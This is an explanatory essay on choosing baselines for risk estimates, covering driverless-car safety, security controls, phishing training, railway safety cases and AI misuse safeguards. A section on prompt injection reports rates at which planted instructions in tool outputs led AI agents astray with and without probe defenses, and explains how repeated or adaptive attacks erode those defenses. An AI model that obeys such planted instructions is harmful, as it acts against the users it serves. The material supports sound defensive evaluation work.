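Some argue that driverless cars should be allowed as soon as they are safer than the average driver, because more people would die during the wait for better cars. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modeling study by Kalra and Groves, which compared introducing slightly better cars early with waiting years for much better ones and found that early introduction prevented more harm. The GHSA, the association of US state highway safety officials, similarly objects in its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* to expecting driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

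Suppose human driving in a region would kill 100 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer could replace all of it now, and cars that are 80% safer will be ready in ten years. Starting now would save 100 lives over the decade. But if a scandal over the first cars delayed the better ones by more than 15 months, more lives would be lost than saved. The risk is real, because according to Teoh and colleagues, a single notorious crash was enough to shut down Uber's driverless program, and another was enough to shut down Cruise's. Early cars might also speed up progress by providing data, which would strengthen the case for starting now.

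People who want a stricter baseline point out that the average driver is a low standard. Teoh and colleagues say that beating the average does not make a driverless car "safe", and Scanlon and colleagues write that being only marginally better than the drivers in serious crashes is not necessarily a goal to aspire to. Waymo does not treat its crash rates as proof that its cars are safe enough, and argues that they are in a separate safety case. The disagreement has become less urgent for Waymo because its cars beat the average by so much, but it matters more for a new company whose cars are 10% better or whose early record looks like Cruise's.

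Riders are also not average drivers. If a Waymo has 18% of the average risk of an injury crash, a careful person whose own risk is a third of the average reduces it by 46% by taking one, not 82%. Someone who would otherwise have driven home drunk reduces it by much more. Just over half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., which suggests that late-night riders gain a great deal. (These rates count injuries to anyone in the crash, so they are only a rough guide to the rider's own safety.)

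Other riders would have taken a bus or walked, so their trips add to total driving. With a crash rate 82% lower than the average human driver's, Waymo can drive 5.6 miles at the same risk as one human mile. Crashes therefore rise if Waymo drives more than 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaces. This can happen even if total driving grows only slightly, so Waymo is wrong to argue that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes.

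A better average can also hide types of crash that are new or have become more common. In Waymo's figures up to June 2026, injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark, but crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind were only 48% lower. Those rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the benchmark's, even though they are less frequent. A change in the mix of crashes is therefore not evidence of a new danger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage but cannot show whether any type of crash has become more frequent.

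Some dangers appear in neither measure. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. A crash count would record one pedestrian injury whether or not the car had stopped. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, such as a collision between two other vehicles swerving around it. This exclusion is reasonable because police data leave out such vehicles too, but a driverless car might cause more of these collisions than a person would. The totals also combine every version of Waymo's software, so a faulty new release would barely change the average at first.

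Comparison with the average driver is least informative about deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, about 6 fatal crashes would be expected in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in 2 over that distance, their underlying rate could still be as high as the human one. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately.

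## Security controls: no control, a substitute control and an adapting attacker

In computer security, the no-control baseline is called inherent risk, the risk an asset would face if nothing protected it. Many organizations start their risk assessments by estimating it, although hardly anyone has seen an asset with no protection. Attackers can also study a safeguard and change what they do, a difficulty that breast screening does not have.

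### Subtracting controls from inherent risk

A risk register lists what could go wrong in an organization, usually with a score for each entry. Staff first score the inherent risk, before controls, and then the residual risk that remains with existing controls in place. Security Art Work's *De-constructing risk management (I)* (2021) adds a third step, in which staff project the risk after planned improvements.

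In many risk registers, a risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. In this invented example, two analysts assess the risk of stolen passwords at the same hospital.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Residual risk | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Reduction credited to the controls | 60% | 33% |

The analysts agree about the hospital's risk with its current controls. They disagree only about the risk in a hospital with no controls, which neither has ever seen, and this makes one analyst's estimate of the risk reduction nearly double the other's. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because a score of 10 does not necessarily mean 40% of the harm of a score of 25.

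Critics object to this guesswork. *Inherent Risk*, from South Africa's institute of risk managers (IRMSA), discusses a paper by Gibson that calls such estimates "highly subjective" and argues that they may do more harm than good. RISK-ACADEMY's *Never compare inherent to residual risk again*, a blog post by an opponent of the practice, cites a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The survey found that these assessments often overstate risk, so organizations spend money on unlikely events.

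According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health has about 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month, half of which a filter blocks. Without the filter, each employee would get roughly 650 more emails a month, many of them malicious. But the health system would soon buy another filter or stop using email, so multiplying the 15 million blocked emails by a normal click rate would exaggerate the harm from losing the filter.

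Causal Capital's *Inherent vs residual exposure* (2012) defends the use of inherent risk, arguing that analysts can model it without asking staff to imagine every control failing at once. The Journal of Accountancy describes a narrower version used by auditors, who judge how prone one item in a company's accounts is to error before considering the related controls. This is easier to picture because the rest of the company carries on as normal.

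The FAIR Institute's *Take another look at inherent risk* separates two common uses of inherent risk: deciding what to assess first and deriving residual risk. A rough guess is good enough to decide that the payroll system matters more than something minor, such as the lunch menu. When the guess is used to derive residual risk, any error in it carries over into the result.

### A controlled trial of phishing training

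An organization can observe a baseline by withholding one control from some people and leaving everything else in place. UC San Diego Health did this with phishing training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed the results for 19,789 employees, who received simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023.

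The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked the link in an email saw an error page. In the other four groups, clicking led to a training page. Two of these groups got a page of advice and two got an interactive exercise. In each pair, one version was general and the other explained the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for.

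The table shows the share of people who clicked on some of the ten emails, with the four training groups averaged together.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

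Before rounding, the average difference is 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email, the month and people's earlier mistakes, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% interval 5% to 14%).

So the training had a small effect. An attacker who writes to a department of 50 people may need only one to click. If each person clicks independently at the average rate in the table, the chance that at least one does is 99.9% without training and 99.8% with it.

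Everyone in the control group still had to take a yearly security course, and the error page may have made some people suspicious, so the group was not a no-control baseline. The trial therefore measures what this kind of training added to what employees already knew. It counted only clicks, so it cannot show whether training led people to report phishing emails faster, which could help the security team protect everyone else.

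Every employee had to take the yearly course, so nobody could test it in the same way. Ho and colleagues instead compared people who had taken it recently with people who had taken it long ago, and found no significant difference in how often they clicked. This is weaker evidence that the course does nothing, because a course with a lasting benefit would produce the same result.

A training company could fairly object that most people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Among employees assigned interactive training, completing a session was associated with 19% lower odds of clicking later. But these people chose to finish, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed the page of advice showed no such benefit, which is some evidence that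 the interactive exercise itself helped. They still leave open whether it would help the people who now close the page. The result for everyone assigned the training is more useful to an organization deciding whether to buy it, because its own staff will probably close the page too.

An earlier experiment was even less favorable to the training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun studied about 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. The training was again a page that appeared after a click. In the group with training, 801 employees clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without. The training was voluntary, so the experiment did not test mandatory training.

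### Before-and-after comparisons

Other studies have reported larger benefits. Ho and colleagues cite two, by Hillman and colleagues and by Kumaraguru and colleagues, in which employees clicked less often over time. Neither study compared the trained employees with a true control group, so clicks may have fallen because the later emails were easier to recognize.

In the San Diego control group, whose members received no training after clicking, 31.0% clicked on the email about vacation policy and only 1.6% on the one about an Outlook password. A company that sent the first email in January and the second in June could report a 95% reduction in clicks without having trained anyone, or a 19-fold increase if it sent them in the opposite order.

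A company could avoid some of this by sending emails of similar difficulty, but it would have to know how difficult they were. The trial's two emails about staff benefits seem similar, but people clicked on one four times as often as on the other. A better solution is to give different employees the same emails in different orders, as UC San Diego Health did. A control group is still necessary, because people may become more or less careful during the year for reasons unrelated to training, such as news of an attack on another hospital.

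### Why better-protected firms can report more incidents

Companies rarely assign controls at random, so much of the evidence on security compares firms that chose a control with firms that didn't. In *SoK* (2021), a review of research on measuring cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can produce spurious results in which more security appears to make things worse. They propose a causal model that explains harm by underlying factors that researchers can measure only indirectly.

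Two of the reasons are that firms differ in how often attackers target them and in how many break-ins they notice. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Bank with many controls | Shop with few controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 1% | 20% |
| Break-ins | 10 | 4 |
| Share of break-ins noticed | 90% | 25% |
| Incidents reported | 9 | 1 |

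The bank reports nine times as many incidents as the shop, although each attack on it is 20 times less likely to succeed. The shop is the wrong baseline for the bank's controls. If the bank had the shop's controls, it would suffer 200 break-ins a year and report 50 of them, because it would notice only a quarter.

Better detection can also distort a comparison of the same firm over time. Suppose the bank noticed only 25% of its 10 yearly break-ins before it installed new monitoring software. Its reports would rise from two or three a year to nine, and a manager who looked only at those reports might conclude that the software had made the bank less safe. Firms may also buy controls in response to a recent attack, which strengthens the apparent link between controls and incidents.

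Researchers can correct for some of this by measuring how exposed each firm is. They can also look for something that leads firms to adopt a control for reasons unrelated to their own risk. For instance, if a supplier discounted the control in only one region, researchers could compare firms there with similar firms elsewhere.

Woods and Böhme think this kind of analysis is most useful for evaluating security measures, and that studying harms alone "breeds fatalism". The San Diego trial found so little benefit that it could also make readers fatalistic. But Ho and colleagues conclude that organizations would probably get a better return from technical controls, including multi-factor authentication with a hardware device. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a physical key. Ho and colleagues did not test it, so they base their argument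 on how it works.

The baseline for that case is an account with only a password. Anyone who steals the password can log in, but with a hardware key they would need the key as well. The gain is smaller for a company that already texts login codes to its staff, because a thief already needs more than the password. But a person can be tricked into giving a code to the wrong site, so the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) does not count these codes as resistant to phishing. It does count FIDO2, a standard many hardware keys use. A company moving from codes to keys should therefore use codes as its baseline.

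Hardware keys would also make training to prevent clicks less valuable, because a stolen password would be useless by itself. Links that install harmful software would be as dangerous as before.

### When a substitute control is good enough

The same payment card standard, PCI DSS, has a stricter test for compensating controls, which are measures that make up for a requirement a business cannot meet. The business must document a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting the requirement. The baseline is the unmet requirement.

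| What the compensating control must do | What would fail |
|---|---|
| Meet the intent and rigor of the original requirement | A looser measure with the same general aim |
| Provide a similar level of defense | A measure that is only better than nothing |
| Go beyond the other requirements in the standard | Something the business already had to do for the same item |
| Address the extra risk from not meeting the requirement | A measure that leaves the new gap open |
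| Work now and in the future | An attempt to make up for a task missed last year |

In one of the standard's examples, a business must encrypt administrators' passwords when it sends them over a network, so that nobody can intercept and read them. A business that cannot do this cannot use its rules on complex passwords or on locking accounts after failed logins as a substitute. Those rules reduce risk compared with having no controls, but they do not stop interception, and the business has to follow them anyway.

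In another example, a business cannot fix a flaw in its software because the supplier has not yet released an update. It could separate the part of its network that runs the software from the rest, let only the necessary devices connect to it, and monitor all traffic to it. These measures can include ones that the standard requires elsewhere, as long as it does not already require them for the item in question.

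A substitute control must therefore do more than beat a no-control baseline. Suppose encryption would stop 95 of 100 attempts to intercept a password and the proposed substitute would stop 40. The substitute would let through 60 attempts, 12 times as many as the 5 that encryption would, so it could hardly provide "a similar level of defense".

The standard does not specify how similar the two levels must be. An independent assessor decides, considering the rest of the business's security, and reviews the decision every year. The FDA's test of equivalence for medical devices also has no general numerical margin. Compensating controls are less likely to drift, however, because the assessor compares each one with the written requirement, not with the substitute that passed the year before.

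Businesses can also use the customized approach. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* (June 2026), this is for organizations that could meet a requirement but choose to achieve its stated objective another way. The Council recommends it only for organizations with strong risk management, because they must design, test and document their own controls. An assessor who helped design a control cannot also assess it. The standard does not allow the customized approach for some requirements.

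Both options treat the original requirement as adequate. If a requirement does little to stop theft, a substitute that matches it will do little too, just as a new medical device can match a poor predicate. An assessor who approves a compensating control has shown that the business has about as much protection as the standard was meant to provide, but would need other evidence to show that this is enough.

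### Prompt injection with and without defenses

AI developers can create a no-control baseline more easily than a hospital can, because they can switch off a model's defenses in a test. In July 2026, Anthropic published such results for prompt injection in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests. VentureBeat (2026), reporting on the previous model's system card, noted that other developers did not break their figures down by type of task.

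The main defense is a set of probes that inspect what the agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser tests, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against two models with extended reasoning turned on. The reductions are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

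| Task and model | Without defenses | With defenses | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 4.94 points | 70% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.38 points | 68% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 2.03 points | 28% |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 0.29 points | 54% |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 31.4 points | 99.7% |
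| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 3.70 points | 100% |

In the coding tests, the probes gave nearly the same relative reduction for both models, but the absolute reduction was 13 times as large for Opus 4.8 because Opus 5 had less risk to remove. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 without probes (0.56%) than against Opus 4.8 with them (2.09%). A company that upgraded from Opus 4.8 without probes to Opus 5 with them would see successful attacks fall by 97%, and most of that reduction would come from the change of model.

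The browser results are the most impressive, but their baseline is a configuration that nobody uses. Anthropic ran the tests in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and acknowledges that Cowork "never runs 'without safeguards'", because every user has at least the probes. The 31.5% therefore measures inherent risk. It is useful for understanding the model, but a Cowork user deciding whether to turn on auto mode needs to know how well the probes work alone, which the July comparison leaves out.

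Anthropic published all three figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on its browser extension succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The new safeguards therefore cut successful attacks by 82.5% compared with the model alone and by 81.6% compared with the old safeguards. These percentages are close only because the old safeguards, like the habitual approver, were hardly different from no control, stopping about one in 20 of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone.

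### The attacker is part of the baseline

These percentages also depend on how often an attacker can try. In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the probes on, successful attempts against Opus 4.8 fell by 70%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 35%, from 23 to 15. In the computer-use tests, successful attempts fell by 28%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the probes would have stopped a persistent attacker.

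VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. By the 200th attempt in one computer-use test, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, a relative reduction of 27%.

Attackers who know about a defense may also make more attempts. In the coding tests, the break-even ratio for Opus 4.8 is 7.03/2.09, or about 3.4. An attacker who made more than 3.4 times as many attempts would, on average, have more successes than before the company installed the probes. Repeated attempts also increase the chance that someone notices the attacker, but a test with a fixed number of attempts does not measure this effect.

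Defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks have often done far worse against attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". Anthropic's own tests differ in how far the attacker adapts. For the browser tests, Anthropic took attacks found while testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer models, which probably makes the newer models look somewhat safer than they would against attackers who had targeted them directly. The Trajectory Labs test of auto mode had the same limitation.

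Changing the attacks can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Both system cards use a test built by the security company Gray Swan, which estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed within 15 attempts. The figure for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had expanded the test from 1,130 attacks to 1,804 and added new scenarios. In the September test, some requests also went to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

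Comparing models across the two documents can easily mislead. Fable 5.1's September score of 1.0% is 50% lower than Opus 5's July score but 79% lower than Opus 5's September score. The second comparison is the fair one because both models faced the same attacks.

Even a shared set of attacks can favor one product. Gray Swan collects its attacks from public competitions, and models that took part usually do worse on the test because people designed the attacks to defeat them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its September comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it then faces attacks designed for other models, while a real attacker can concentrate on the product a company uses.

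An estimate of risk without a safeguard depends on the particular attacker as well as the unprotected system. To use the estimate, readers need to know how many attempts the attacker made and whether the attacker had a chance to adapt to the defense. The attacker may also make more or fewer attacks once the safeguard is in place.

An attacker's adaptation can also help the defender. A thief who meets a hardware key may give up and try another company, so the first company's risk falls by more than you would predict from a test of the key. But if the thief succeeds there, the total harm may hardly fall. A company buying keys for itself can reasonably count the whole reduction in its own risk, but a government deciding whether to subsidize them needs a baseline that includes both companies.

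## Safety cases: arguing from a comparison or from a limit

An assessor who approves a substitute security control assumes that the original requirement was good enough. In industries such as nuclear power, the operator must also defend that assumption in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. "Safe enough" can mean that the risk is below a fixed limit or that it is no greater than a risk people already accept, and many safety cases use both standards.

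### How a safety case is built

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's AI example, the objective is that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the system cannot perform any of a list of dangerous tasks. Test results support that claim, and experts vouch for the list. The scope includes who can use the system and how much further training it can have before the developer must write a new safety case.

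The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move away from detailed rules. The regulator set goals, and the operator had to show how it met them. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

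One example, a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires, has to meet both a fixed limit and a comparison. It must identify 95% of the active fires it photographs, and its false alerts must not exceed those of the current service, which average 52 a month. The satellite could meet the fixed limit and still miss more fires than the current service, if that service found 98% of them. It could also meet the comparison with 52 false alerts a month, even if fire crews already considered that too many.

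### A fixed limit, an existing system or the next safeguard

A company that makes a significant change to a railway in the EU has to show that the risks are acceptable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* gives it three options: follow a recognized code of practice, compare the changed system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. The estimate may have to meet a fixed limit, such as the maximum failure rates that Global Railway Review describes for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic. The company chooses which option to use, so it can pick the one that is easiest to satisfy.

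If a company chooses a comparison, the existing system must be "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". Van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that the method assumes the current situation is safe. The regulation partly guards against the kind of drift seen in medical devices. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must add up all the safety-related changes to the same part of the railway since the last full assessment, so several small changes can together trigger a new one.

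France has a stricter form of comparison, known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"). Its current version, GAME, replaces "as good" with "equivalent" and covers new and modified metros and trams. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state body that oversees their safety, restricts the choice of reference system and what the comparison can include, because the choice of reference determines how safe the new system has to be.

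| Rule in the French guide | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| The reference system has run for at least two years with no accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect | Copying an untested or faulty system |
| The new system must take account of current standards and good practice | Copying an outdated system |
| Metros are compared with metros, and trams with trams | Choosing an easier comparison |
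| Lives saved because travelers give up their cars do not count | Lowering rail standards because roads are worse |
| Fewer accidents to individuals cannot offset a greater risk of derailments, collisions or fires | Accepting more disasters in exchange for fewer everyday accidents |

The rule about cars is the most debatable. A new metro that was twice as dangerous as existing ones could still be much safer than driving, so it would save lives if enough drivers switched to it. STRMTG excludes this benefit because counting it would lower the safety of future rail systems. That makes sense if the city can afford a metro that meets the usual standard. If that standard prevents the line from being built, people will keep driving and more of them will die.

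Two years without a serious accident is also weak evidence about how often disasters happen. A line that averages one serious derailment every 20 years has about a 90% chance of going any two years without one.

Under the UK's rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the operator compares the current system with a baseline of that system plus the next safeguard it could add. The operator must add that safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

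In the opening example, the company's automatic check misses 15 dangerous actions a month, each causing $2,000 of harm. Suppose a second check, costing $25,000 a month, would catch 9 of the 15 and so prevent $18,000 of harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to buy it anyway, because a cost of 1.4 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. With both checks in place, 6 misses remain. Suppose having experts review every action would catch 4 of those, preventing $8,000 of harm, but would cost $150,000 a month. That is 19 times the benefit, so the company could reasonably stop at two checks.

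| Rule | First check alone, 15 misses | Both checks, 6 misses |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 misses a month | Fails | Passes |
| At least as good as the habitual approver, 85 misses | Passes | Passes |
| At least as good as the careful expert, 5 misses | Fails | Fails |
| ALARP | Fails | Passes |

The ALARP result depends on which options the company considers. If it leaves out the second check, the first one passes on its own. A new or cheaper product can also turn a pass into a fail, even if the system's risk hasn't changed.

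### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to an AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm if it answered every question. Its hypothetical developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of giving such help, so the developer argues that safeguards keep the risk low. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts.

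The top claim is that the assistant does not increase a certain class of risk by more than a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could increase the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- With the safeguards and the developer's procedures in place, the increase from that route stays below T.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place for as long as the assistant is available.

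The second claim takes the most work to support, starting with a test. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need. The developer then pays a red team, people hired to attack the safeguards, to get useful answers to these requests. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled in a given time. Bans would interrupt the test, so testers who would have been banned carry on, and the developer adds the time they would have lost, which a separate team measures. The developer combines the curves to estimate how much time the safeguards add for any number of requests. The testers need to be at least as skilled and motivated as real misusers, or the estimate will be too high.

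An "uplift model" then converts time into harm:

expected harm = attempts a year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average chance of success depends on how long people persist and how likely they are to have succeeded by then. In the model, safeguards affect only the second of these, by slowing people down. Suppose a misuser makes Q requests a week with an unguarded model, so r requests take r/Q weeks. If the safeguards add E(r) weeks, then:

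chance of success after r/Q + E(r) weeks with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q weeks without them

In the following invented example, the safeguards triple the time needed to make the same progress, so someone who persists for three months gets only as far as they would in one month without the safeguards.

| How long people persist | Attempts a year | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
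|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

If each success does $100 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year with no AI, $270 million with the unguarded AI and $50 million with the safeguarded one. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm expected with no AI from the harm expected with the safeguarded AI, so the uplift is $30 million a year. The developer compares that figure with T.

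### Changing the baseline in the misuse example

Suppose T is $35 million a year. Whether the assistant passes depends on what the developer subtracts.

| Baseline | Expected harm in the baseline | Change with the safeguarded AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | $20 million | +$30 million | Passes |
| Similar assistants already available | $45 million | +$5 million | Passes |
| The same AI without safeguards | $270 million | −$220 million | Passes |
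| No risk at all | $0 | +$50 million | Fails |

The developer could truthfully say that its safeguards reduce harm by 81%, while a critic could say that the assistant makes harm two and a half times as high as it would be without AI. The test is meaningless if the baseline is the unguarded AI, because any safeguard that did not increase harm would pass.

The first two rows can be hard to tell apart in practice. Clymer and colleagues describe the baseline both as a world where "the AI assistant is not deployed" and as one with no AI assistant deployed. The first description could include other companies' assistants and the second apparently does not. (AI developers' own policies differ on this point.)

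The threshold T also depends on a comparison. Clymer and colleagues want safeguards to reduce the risk to about that of a less capable model that has no safeguards and sits at a lower risk level. The developer then has to express that model's risk as a number, so T is only as sound as the earlier judgment that this risk was acceptable.

Subtracting a baseline also makes it harder to be cautious. Clymer and colleagues want experts to choose conservative values, which usually means assuming the worst. But a high estimate of harm without the AI favors the developer, because it reduces the calculated uplift. If the true figure for harm without the AI in the example were $10 million instead of $20 million, the uplift would be $40 million and the assistant would fail. A cautious analyst therefore has to assume high risk with the AI and low risk without it.

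The model also holds the number of attempts fixed. If the assistant's availability encouraged people to make 150 attempts a year instead of 100, expected harm would rise to $75 million and the uplift to $55 million, well above T. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them conservative. Here, that would mean assuming more attempts in the world with the AI than in the world without it.

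The developer keeps testing after launch, because more people will be looking for weaknesses. If it expects the risk to exceed T, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues suppose that the safeguards suddenly fail completely. Misuse along this route takes time, so the risk takes three months to reach T, and a one-month response is fast enough. They accept that it would be too slow for harm that someone could cause within days.

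Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to write the example, presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible path and mentions others, such as strengthening society's defenses. The example is also hypothetical, and *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, says that work on real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

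### Results with and without safeguards

To compare an AI with and without its safeguards, outsiders need evaluation results for both versions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish both sets of results or, if publication would be dangerous, share them confidentially with a government body. They found that companies rarely reported both. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model, but Anthropic had reported only on versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, and Google only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards.

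Testing a model without safeguards shows what a misuser could do after getting around them or stealing the model, but not whether the safeguards work. A test with safeguards shows how the product responded to the attacks that were tried, but not how much more harm it could cause if the safeguards failed. Suppose two assistants each have an expected harm of $50 million a year with safeguards, but without them one would cause $60 million and the other $270 million. A report that gave only the $50 million figure would make them look equally safe, although a failure of the safeguards would add $10 million in one case and $220 million in the other.

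Bowen and colleagues describe what a company should conclude from each combination.

| | Safeguards refuse reliably | Safeguards often fail to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Probably safe to release, even if anyone can download the model | May be safe now, but a more capable model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous abilities found | May be safe with restricted access, if the company protects the model from theft | Not ready for any release |

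They tried this on four models from 2024. To estimate ability, they used multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused. They then tested the safeguards with 39 open-ended questions that a filter had classed as unsafe.

| Model | Correct answers, multiple choice | Complied with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
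| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% correct is the most a company should accept, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 was suitable only for restricted access, and the other two might have been safe for anyone to download. With a limit of 80%, all four might have been suitable for release. Bowen and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration. They had no access to versions without safeguards, and the two columns measure different things, so the difference between the columns doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

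Even a company that publishes both results leaves out the harm expected with no AI, which Clymer and colleagues subtract. In the misuse example, the drop from $270 million to $50 million shows that the safeguards greatly reduce expected harm. But without the $20 million, readers cannot calculate how much risk the assistant adds.

Bowen and colleagues also answer the objection that a safety case needs only one argument, so a company can stop testing once it shows either that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards hold. They reply that companies and governments need both results to plan for stronger models and failed safeguards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the idea that a safety case ends testing a straw man, because safety engineers keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service. But this reassessment would presumably need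 both results too, so the dispute does little to weaken the argument for publishing them.

### Comparing without knowing who is right

All these calculations need an estimate of how often each system fails. MARIA, the method from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is for cases where nobody has that estimate. Chen and colleagues list four reasons it may be missing. The truth may be unknowable, as when a court detains someone and never learns what they would have done if released. It may emerge years later, as when an approved supplier turns out to be a fraud. It may be too expensive to establish, or an organization may prefer not to look.

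MARIA replaces error rates with things an evaluator can measure automatically. One group of measures covers predictability, such as whether a system gives the same answer when asked twice or changes it when someone rewords the question. Another covers capability, including benchmark scores and agreement with human reviewers. The last uses games in which two systems compete, for example to persuade each other. The evaluator calls one system better only if it is at least as good as the other on every chosen dimension and better on at least one.

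Chen and colleagues tried the first two groups on the organization that wanted AI to replace one of its two application scorers. They scored each application ten times and found both the AI and the human reviewers stable. The AI agreed with the human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and it was slightly more sensitive to rewording. Early signs suggested that it might favor large suppliers. It also brought risks that human scorers do not, such as hidden instructions in an application. Chen and colleagues publish no figures for these findings, so readers cannot judge how large the differences were.

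MARIA assumes that the risk from human scorers is tolerable, whereas EU railway rules require evidence from use that a reference system is safe. Another weakness is that consistent scores can be wrong. A scorer who gives every application a 3 is perfectly consistent, but the scores are useless. Agreement between scorers can mislead even more. In an invented example, two people each accept or reject the same 100 applications. If they make the same 15 mistakes and no others, they agree on all 100 applications but are both wrong about 15.

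| Second scorer | Wrong decisions | Agreement with the first person |
|---|---|---|
| The other person | 15 | 100% |
| AI that makes 5 different mistakes | 5 | 80% |
| AI that makes the same 15 mistakes and 5 more | 20 | 95% |

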